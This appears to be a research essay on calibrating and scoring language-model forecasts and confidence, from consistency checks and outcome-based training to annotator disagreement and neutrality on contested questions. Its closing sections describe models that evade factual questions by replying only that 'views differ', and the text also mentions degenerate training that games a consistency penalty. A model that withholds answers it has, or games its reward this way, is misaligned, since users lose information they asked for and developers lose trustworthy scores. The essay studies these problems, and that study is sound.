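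Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. If each probability is the price of a contract that pays one dollar if that candidate wins, a trader who sells one contract on each collects $1.20. At most one candidate can win, so the trader pays out at most $1.00 and keeps at least $0.20. Such a guaranteed profit is called a *Dutch book*. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a Dutch book exists if and only if no single probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. The size of the guaranteed profit therefore measures how inconsistent the probabilities are, and computing it doesn't require knowing any outcomes.

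*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) automates this test. A language model takes forecasting questions and writes logically related ones, and the forecaster answers each separately. A program then computes the largest profit a trader could guarantee under a logarithmic pricing rule. Under this rule, a trader who lowers a price from 60% to 50% loses ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18 if the event happens and gains ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 if it doesn't. In the election example, the trader lowers both prices to 50% and gains at least 0.04. The rule gives more weight to contradictions near 0% and 100%. For an event and its opposite, forecasts of 50% and 60% allow a profit of 0.010, while 89% and 1% allow about 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%.

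Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles. The answers were already known, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. The table shows the correlations for seven of the ten checks. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The last column, worked out from the rules, shows whether a forecaster who always says 50% would pass.

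| Check | What must hold | Platform questions | News questions | Always 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| And–or | P + Q = (P and Q) + (P or Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
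| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q without P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| Two-step conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

Some of the correlation arises because stronger models do better across tasks. Error rates on the college part of the MMLU exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency was only somewhat more informative about those scores than a general exam was.

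Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 of them for the probabilities that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. Less consistent models tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency and Brier score. Consistency varied far more than accuracy. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting a model's inconsistencies ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

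These checks can expose problems that repeating a question would miss. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models, gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, but its answers to related questions still contradicted one another slightly. Adding an irrelevant note to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the contradictions worse.

The main drawback for abstention is that all these correlations compare forecasters, so they can help a developer choose a model but don't show which of its forecasts to withhold.

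### Consistent and still wrong

A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its negation passes the negation check without knowing anything. Always saying 50% passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails correlated best with accuracy on the news questions, which suggests that a useful set of checks needs to include some that this strategy fails.

More consistency checks would not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one precise outcome, such as every stock rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly consistent. Consistency can be checked without labels, so the two-worlds argument applies to it too.

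Removing a contradiction helps a little. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier theorem showing that moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowers their total squared error whatever happens. If a model gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, changing both to 50% lowers the average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25. But if the event happens, the forecast for the event itself gets worse. The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total across all the questions, and a user may have asked only one of them.

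A contradiction could also be a reason to abstain. If a model gives an event 80% and its opposite 40%, the second number implies only 60% for the event. At τ = 0.75, the model would answer based on the first number but not the second, so the cautious choice is to abstain. Dragonevskiy proposes abstaining when a trader can find a guaranteed profit, but does not test this experimentally.

### Whether training for consistency improves accuracy

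So far, making forecasts more consistent has not reliably made them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by generating related questions and removing the contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

Dragonevskiy trained the model itself, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A control version learned only from facts with known answers. A second version also received a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from its contradictions, either between a statement and its negation or between two formats of the same question. The typical profit on negations fell from 0.237 before training to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. The model could remove its contradictions by assigning everything a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities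 that were consistent with one another but not with the facts. The second version averaged 78.9% accuracy on new facts, compared with 86.2% for the control.

Adding a Brier penalty on known facts mostly prevented the collapse. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the control, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. Consistency training therefore neither reduced accuracy nor clearly improved it once labels kept the probabilities tied to the facts. The recipe was less stable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four collapsed.

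### Rewards from real outcomes

Once an event's outcome is known, it can serve as the label that consistency checks lack. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and company news. The model received only articles published before a chosen date and gave a probability *p* that the event would happen. A separate model then looked up the outcome. The reward was ln *p* if the event happened and ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't, so a forecast of 90% scored −0.11 if the event happened and −2.30 if it didn't. The training method, GRPO, compared four forecasts for each question.

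| Test questions | Brier score: before → after | Calibration error: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 293 from the platform Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

Before training, the model was barely better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, training also raised the tournament score of a much stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. Always forecasting the previous tournament's rate of "yes" outcomes would have scored 22.3.

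The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than having outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rules on 965 new questions, and every trained version had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, and training on the log score gave the lowest calibration error.

These rewards train a model to give probabilities rather than to abstain. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a version in which a missing forecast receives −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50% under the Brier score. An honest forecast of *p* receives −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is never below −0.25, so the model gains nothing by declining to forecast. The developer can apply the threshold afterwards. At τ = 0.75, the system would answer "yes" above 75%,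 answer "no" below 25%, and abstain in between.

Training on outcomes can also make a model overconfident, because a single outcome is a noisy guide to a probability, like a single attempt at a problem in DCPO. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training can push forecasts towards the extremes and suggests stopping early. A 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, adds that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened.

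### Open-ended forecasts and the reply "Unknown"

Questions such as "Who will be the next prime minister?" require a model to give both an answer and a probability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 such questions generated from news articles. They first tried the reward Damani and colleagues used in RLCR. That reward is almost flat when the chance of being right is small, and with it the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples.

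Adding another point for a right answer reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy. A guess with a 10% chance of being right now earns 0.11 on average instead of 0.01 if the model states its confidence honestly. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so honest confidence still earns the highest average score. The model guesses more often but gives weak guesses low confidence, and the developer can still withhold them.

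Better forecasts were not always more consistent. On questions that resolve by 2028, the profit a trader could make from OpenForecaster's contradictions was 15% lower overall than for the original model, but 46% higher for negations. The 15% figure appears in the paper's detailed table and in the post *OpenForecaster*, but the paper's main text gives 44%.

### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers mostly train and test models on past events that the models supposedly haven't seen. If the answer leaks, a model can score well without forecasting. It may also learn to be confident based on clues it won't have when the outcome is still unknown.

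Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several kinds of leak:

- The existence of a graded question can reveal its answer. If a tester in 2025 can already grade "Will we find alien life before 2040?", the answer must be "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another allowed deductions like this.
- Search engines use later knowledge even when restricted by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.
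- A model may know about events after its official cutoff date. Only its release date is a firm limit.
- Training on one event can reveal another. A model that has learned who won an election can work out who won the primaries.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff.

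Chandak and colleagues found the answer written in more than 40% of their selected questions, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting. They used fixed monthly copies of news articles, with a cutoff one month before each outcome, and tested only on events after Qwen3's release in April 2025. Turtel and colleagues' test of a Qwen3 model starts in February 2025, so the model's training data could have included some of the test's earliest outcomes.

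### The cost of waiting

Training on events that haven't happened yet avoids most leaks. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models forecast 500 events each evening, looked up the outcomes the next evening, and then updated the models. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over eight days. But on average 35.65% of the questions had no available outcome by the deadline, and the researchers discarded them. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, so the remaining questions may overrepresent events that go to plan.

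This selection can become severe with longer deadlines. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen within ten years, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the decade. After one year, about three have happened and the other 97 questions are still open. A developer who trains only on the resolved questions would have only "yes" answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date, which excludes most long-range questions.

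### Whether the calibration carries over

Training a model to forecast seems to improve its calibration on some other questions too. Chandak and colleagues report that OpenForecaster was better calibrated than the original model on SimpleQA, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. They suggest replacing its low-confidence answers with "I do not know". All three benchmarks have short, known answers, so this doesn't show that the calibration would extend to a research problem or a legal memo.

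Transfer can be limited even within forecasting. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on yes-or-no questions, its score on open-ended questions barely changed, from −0.009 to 0.004. A model that claims no confidence scores 0. Training on the same number of open-ended questions raised the score to 0.086. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that standard methods for correcting a model's probabilities made calibration worse on 3,208 questions from another platform, Kalshi, while the paper's own method did not.

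### Which frontier questions resolve in time

Outcome training suits questions that will have a clear answer within days or months, such as those about elections, court rulings, economic statistics and company decisions. It could also suit scientific questions with a scheduled result, such as whether a drug trial will meet its main goal or a planned experiment will replicate a finding. A developer can collect many such questions, grade the answers easily and check the model's calibration on new questions before the model is obsolete.

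Answers that arrive later are much less useful for questions about a policy's effects over 20 years, because they would arrive long after developers had replaced the model. Questions about what would have happened under a different policy never resolve. Consistency checks still work on forecasts of distant events. Andrews and Sarkar measured contradictions in forecasts two, five and ten years ahead, but nobody can yet say how accurate those forecasts are.

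An open conjecture may be settled next month or never. A developer can turn it into a forecasting question by asking whether someone will publish a proof by a certain date, and that question will have an answer by then. But a model trained on such questions learns how quickly mathematicians and AI systems find proofs. It could correctly give a conjecture that is almost certainly true a 5% chance of being proved within a year.

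## Contested questions with no single right answer

A vote count shows whether an election forecast was right, but no later event will settle whether euthanasia should be legal. Informed people can agree on the facts and still answer the question differently. A developer who wants a model to be calibrated on such questions therefore has to choose what its probabilities refer to.

Questions can lack an agreed answer for several reasons, and the best reply depends on the reason.

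| Why there is no agreed answer | Example | What *p* can refer to | Fitting reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several answers are correct | "Name a drug for a headache" | The chance that the answer is one of the correct ones | Give one answer or a list |
| The question is ambiguous | "Who won the football final?" | The chance of being right about what the user meant | Ask, or answer each reading |
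| Experts disagree about a fact | "Does this drug slow dementia?" | The chance that the claim is true | Describe the disagreement and give a probability |
| People disagree about values | "Should euthanasia be legal?" | The share of a stated group that holds a view | Describe the main positions and answer the factual parts |

"I don't know" is rarely the best answer to these questions. It is appropriate when the model knows none of the correct answers or has no good idea what experts think.

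### When several answers are correct

Methods based on agreement treat varied answers as a sign of ignorance, which is a mistake when all the answers are right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, illustrate this with headache drugs. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so its self-consistency is 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it again gives 18 right answers, but 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, so self-consistency is 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.6 for ibuprofen. At a threshold of τ = 0.75, a developer would withhold either answer, although a randomly chosen sample is right 90% of the time.

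To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Many ask for one person who received a certain award between two dates, so widening the date range adds correct answers without otherwise changing the question. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Stated confidence | P(True) |
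| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% | 76.8% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% | 75.4% |

As the questions got easier, self-consistency went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. Stated confidence and P(True) changed much less, but both were too high throughout.

When questions had six correct answers instead of one, self-consistency was 15.4 points lower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 5.6 points lower for the 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers' explanation is that the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and alternates among them.

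The researchers' correction, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the text of all its sampled answers, instead of looking only at the most common answer. Adding up each answer's share of the samples would be useless because the shares always total 100%, and when the researchers tried it, the AUROC was exactly 0.50. The text probabilities have no fixed total, so a high sum can indicate that the model strongly favours a few answers.

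SCA's improvement over the other methods is small. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, SCA had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for self-consistency and 0.725 for semantic entropy. On questions with one correct answer, SCA and self-consistency were about equal (0.805 and 0.802).

SCA's score may not be a probability. Taken literally, the formula counts a repeated sample every time it appears, so the total can exceed 1, and a developer would need an answer key to convert it into *p*. SCA also gives each question a single score, so in the headache example the two wrong samples would get the same score as the 18 right ones.

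### When the question is ambiguous

Ambiguous questions also make a model's answers vary, but an answer to the wrong reading doesn't help the user. Suppose someone asks who won the football final, and the model thinks there is a 60% chance that they mean soccer and a 40% chance that they mean American football. It has a 95% chance of being right about either final. If it answers only about soccer, its chance of answering the intended question correctly is 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%, which is below the threshold τ = 0.75. If it gives both results, the chance is 95%.

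Asking the user which sport they mean also leads to a 95% chance, but it takes an extra turn. The extra turn is worthwhile when each reading needs a long answer, or when the model is about to act on its interpretation and could do damage.

Context can make a clarifying question unnecessary. If the user has been discussing the Premier League and there is a 95% chance they mean soccer, answering about soccer alone succeeds about 90% of the time. OpenAI's latest rules for its models include a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

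A question can also rest on a false premise, as when a user asks why a country left a treaty it never joined. No direct answer would be right, so the model should correct the premise. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list clearer guidance on false and unsupported premises among the changes made in August.

### Calibration when annotators disagree

When people disagree about a label, researchers usually treat the majority's choice as correct and measure calibration against it. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this penalises a model for accurately representing the disagreement.

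Suppose annotators split 60/40 on every item in a dataset. A model that predicts the votes perfectly gives each majority label a probability of 60%. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% but its confidence is only 60%, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.40. To reduce the error to 0, the model would have to assign a probability of 100% to labels that 40% of annotators disagreed with.

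Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the votes on each item. Their strictest measure takes the difference for each label, ignores the sign, adds the differences and halves the total. If the model gives 80% and 20% where people split 60/40, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. On the 100 items, the two measures rank models in opposite orders:

| Confidence in the majority label | Calibration error against the majority | Distance from the votes |
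| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

Whether the model should abstain also depends on the choice of target. At τ = 0.75, answering earns 0.25 points per item if the target is the majority answer. If the target is the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, answering loses 0.15 points on average, so the model should abstain.

The problem also appears in real data. The ChaosNLI dataset contains sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. For "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 voted "follows", 34 "contradicts" and 31 "neither". On one part of the dataset, predictions that exactly matched the human votes had a calibration error of 0.25 when scored against the majority answer. RoBERTa,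 an older language model, appeared better calibrated, with an error of 0.14.

Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens all of a model's probabilities by one adjustable amount. This reduced RoBERTa's calibration error to a low 0.03, but the model's average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and it matched the votes closely on fewer items than before.

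Training a model to match the split in annotators' votes requires many votes per question. If a population is split 60/40, a sample of 100 annotators will usually give the population's majority answer between 50% and 70% of the vote. With 20 annotators, the range is roughly 40% to 80%.

### Popularity is not truth

One objection to distribution matching is that people's judgements can be wrong. If 60% of people believe a myth, a model that matches their judgements perfectly gives the myth 60%. Supporters can reply that this number measures how many people believe the myth, not how likely it is to be true, but the reply works only if the model makes this clear to the user.

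Even as a description of people, the number depends on who voted. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one population's votes are not universally correct and that a single set of votes may combine different groups. A 60/40 split could come from people who are all unsure, or from two communities that each agree internally, in which case the average describes neither community.

When experts disagree about a fact, the share who believe a claim is evidence about whether it's true, but it isn't *p*, the probability that the claim is true. If 60 of 100 specialists think a drug works and all of them rely on the same two trials, their opinions add little to the evidence from those trials. A model could report both numbers, for example that 60% of specialists think the drug works but the evidence supports only a 50% chance that it does. Researchers can check the first number now with a survey, but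 they need better trials to check the second.

Social scientists face this problem when they use language models to rate texts. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) tested eight models on 14 qualities, including politeness, hate speech and funniness. They treat a human rating as ground truth and count a model's score as correct if it falls within a set distance of that rating, such as 10 points on a 100-point scale.

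These labels record different kinds of judgement. Raters are instructed to give their intuitive personal judgement of politeness, but for funniness they are instructed to judge whether a headline would amuse a large audience, whatever their own views. An average rating can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a text 20 and half give it 80, the average is 50, and a model that answers 50 counts as correct even though no rater chose that score.

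GPT-5-mini's scores followed the human ratings most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.605, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.466. The lowest error of any model and method was 0.180.

Wang, Deng and Yang also showed how abstaining based on poor confidence estimates can distort research. They estimated the relationship between changes in consumer prices and how "hawkish" the US Federal Reserve's minutes were, meaning how much the minutes favoured tighter monetary policy. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's. When they kept only the sentences on which GPT-5-nano stated a confidence above 90%, the coefficient fell to 0.026, even further from the human-label result. They tested one model on 37 documents, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

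Their remedy is to train a small classifier on the language model's scores and stated confidence. If the model gives a score with 80% confidence, the training target assigns 80% to that score and divides the other 20% among the other scores. Averaged over nine measures, calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.23, and the Brier score fell from 0.376 to 0.248. The classifier therefore reduces overconfidence, but its Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 that always stating 50% would give. The targets also come from the model's stated confidence, so the classifier does not learn how much the raters disagreed.

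### Rewarding honest opinions

A model can match people's judgements only if people report them honestly. The ChaosNLI instructions warned annotators that a program would estimate their accuracy and that low accuracy might disqualify them. An annotator with an unusual reading of a sentence therefore had a reason to report the label they expected others to choose.

The *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is a scoring method designed to remove that temptation. Like peer prediction between models, it needs no answer key. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answer then earns

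ln(actual share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The scoring rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that the population is split either 80/20 or 60/40 in favour of A, with equal probability. Someone who holds A should predict that 71% of people hold A, and someone who holds B should predict that 67% do. If the true split is 60/40, the average prediction is about 69.5% for A and 30.4% for B. Each person who holds A then scores ln(0.60/0.695) ≈ −0.15, and each person who holds B scores ln(0.40/0.304) ≈ +0.27.

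The people who answered A lost points, but they could not have known that they would. The expected scores before anyone sees the result are:

| Person's real view | Expected score for answering A | Expected score for answering B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.06 | +0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth, provided the others do too. Like peer prediction, the method assumes a shared prior, and it also needs a large group.

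The method can make a count of opinions more honest, but it does not show that B is the right answer. On factual questions, an unexpectedly common answer can signal knowledge. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania may also know that many others would say Philadelphia, so "Harrisburg" is more common than predicted. Prelec developed this idea with H. S. Seung and J. McCoy in a 2017 paper in *Nature*, and MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists applications to medical diagnosis, chess, art and political forecasting. On a question of values, an opinion may be more common than predicted simply because its holders keep quiet about it, so the score can't determine which opinion is right.

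### What developers ask of their models

Developers have to decide how a model should behave on questions of values, and some publish their decisions, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the current version, dated 29 October 2026, as organised around five values. Two of them bear directly on contested questions. As Newsroom America summarises them, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Together they favour informing users and leaving the choice to them.

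OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives more detail on how the previous version worked. Truthfulness and objectivity were defaults that only an explicit instruction could override. A user could therefore ask for a one-sided debate speech, but the model was not supposed to shift its answers to match a user's apparent politics. OpenAI also acknowledged that models often face questions with no universally accepted morally correct answer, and that greater intelligence alone does not settle them.

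These rules do not require the model to stay silent. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists user-level rules from an earlier version, which include taking an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Another guideline was that no topic is off limits, except under the safety rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the October version similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

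Models do not always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 84% average adherence to Anthropic's published rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. All these models are now old. Developers also write different rules, so a higher average does not show that a model is more even-handed.

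The public does not fully agree with the rules either. OpenAI compared people's preferences among replies with a model's rankings based on the Spec, and the two matched about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty and on objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People may therefore support objectivity in general but disagree about what an objective reply to a political question looks like.

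### Neutrality or evasion

There is a good case for training a model not to share opinions on values. One model talks to so many people that even a slight lean could influence public opinion more than any single commentator does. A high *p* also can't justify the lean, because no fact would make the opinion correct.

Critics reply that neutrality can conceal a position. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, about an earlier version of the Spec, argues that OpenAI can't separate "important context" from controversy, since people disagree about which context is important. A news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, points out that OpenAI's research on political bias never defines bias. OpenAI's tests check whether ChatGPT expresses personal political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side. A model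 could pass all three and still present a well-established finding as one side's opinion.

This false balance is a calibration error. If the evidence gives a claim a 97% chance of being true, a model should state the claim at τ = 0.75 even if 40% of the public rejects it. The disagreement is worth mentioning, but it does not lower *p*.

Many political questions combine facts and values. Whether a city should raise its minimum wage to $20 depends partly on how many jobs would be lost, a factual question on which economists may disagree. It also depends on how to weigh those jobs against higher pay for other workers. A useful reply gives an estimate of the job losses, with its uncertainty, and sets out the main positions on how to weigh them. A model that only replies "That is a political question" gives the user neither. The facts and values are not fully separate, because choosing to measure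 jobs instead of poverty or prices already reflects a judgement about what matters.

A tester can check for evasion by asking the factual parts of a contested question separately. If a model gives an estimate with 90% confidence when the question stands alone, but responds only that "views differ" when the same question comes up in a political argument, it is withholding an answer it has. Training could produce this behavior if developers rewarded every refusal on a political subject. Some factual parts have reference answers, so developers can grade them even when they can't grade the whole reply.
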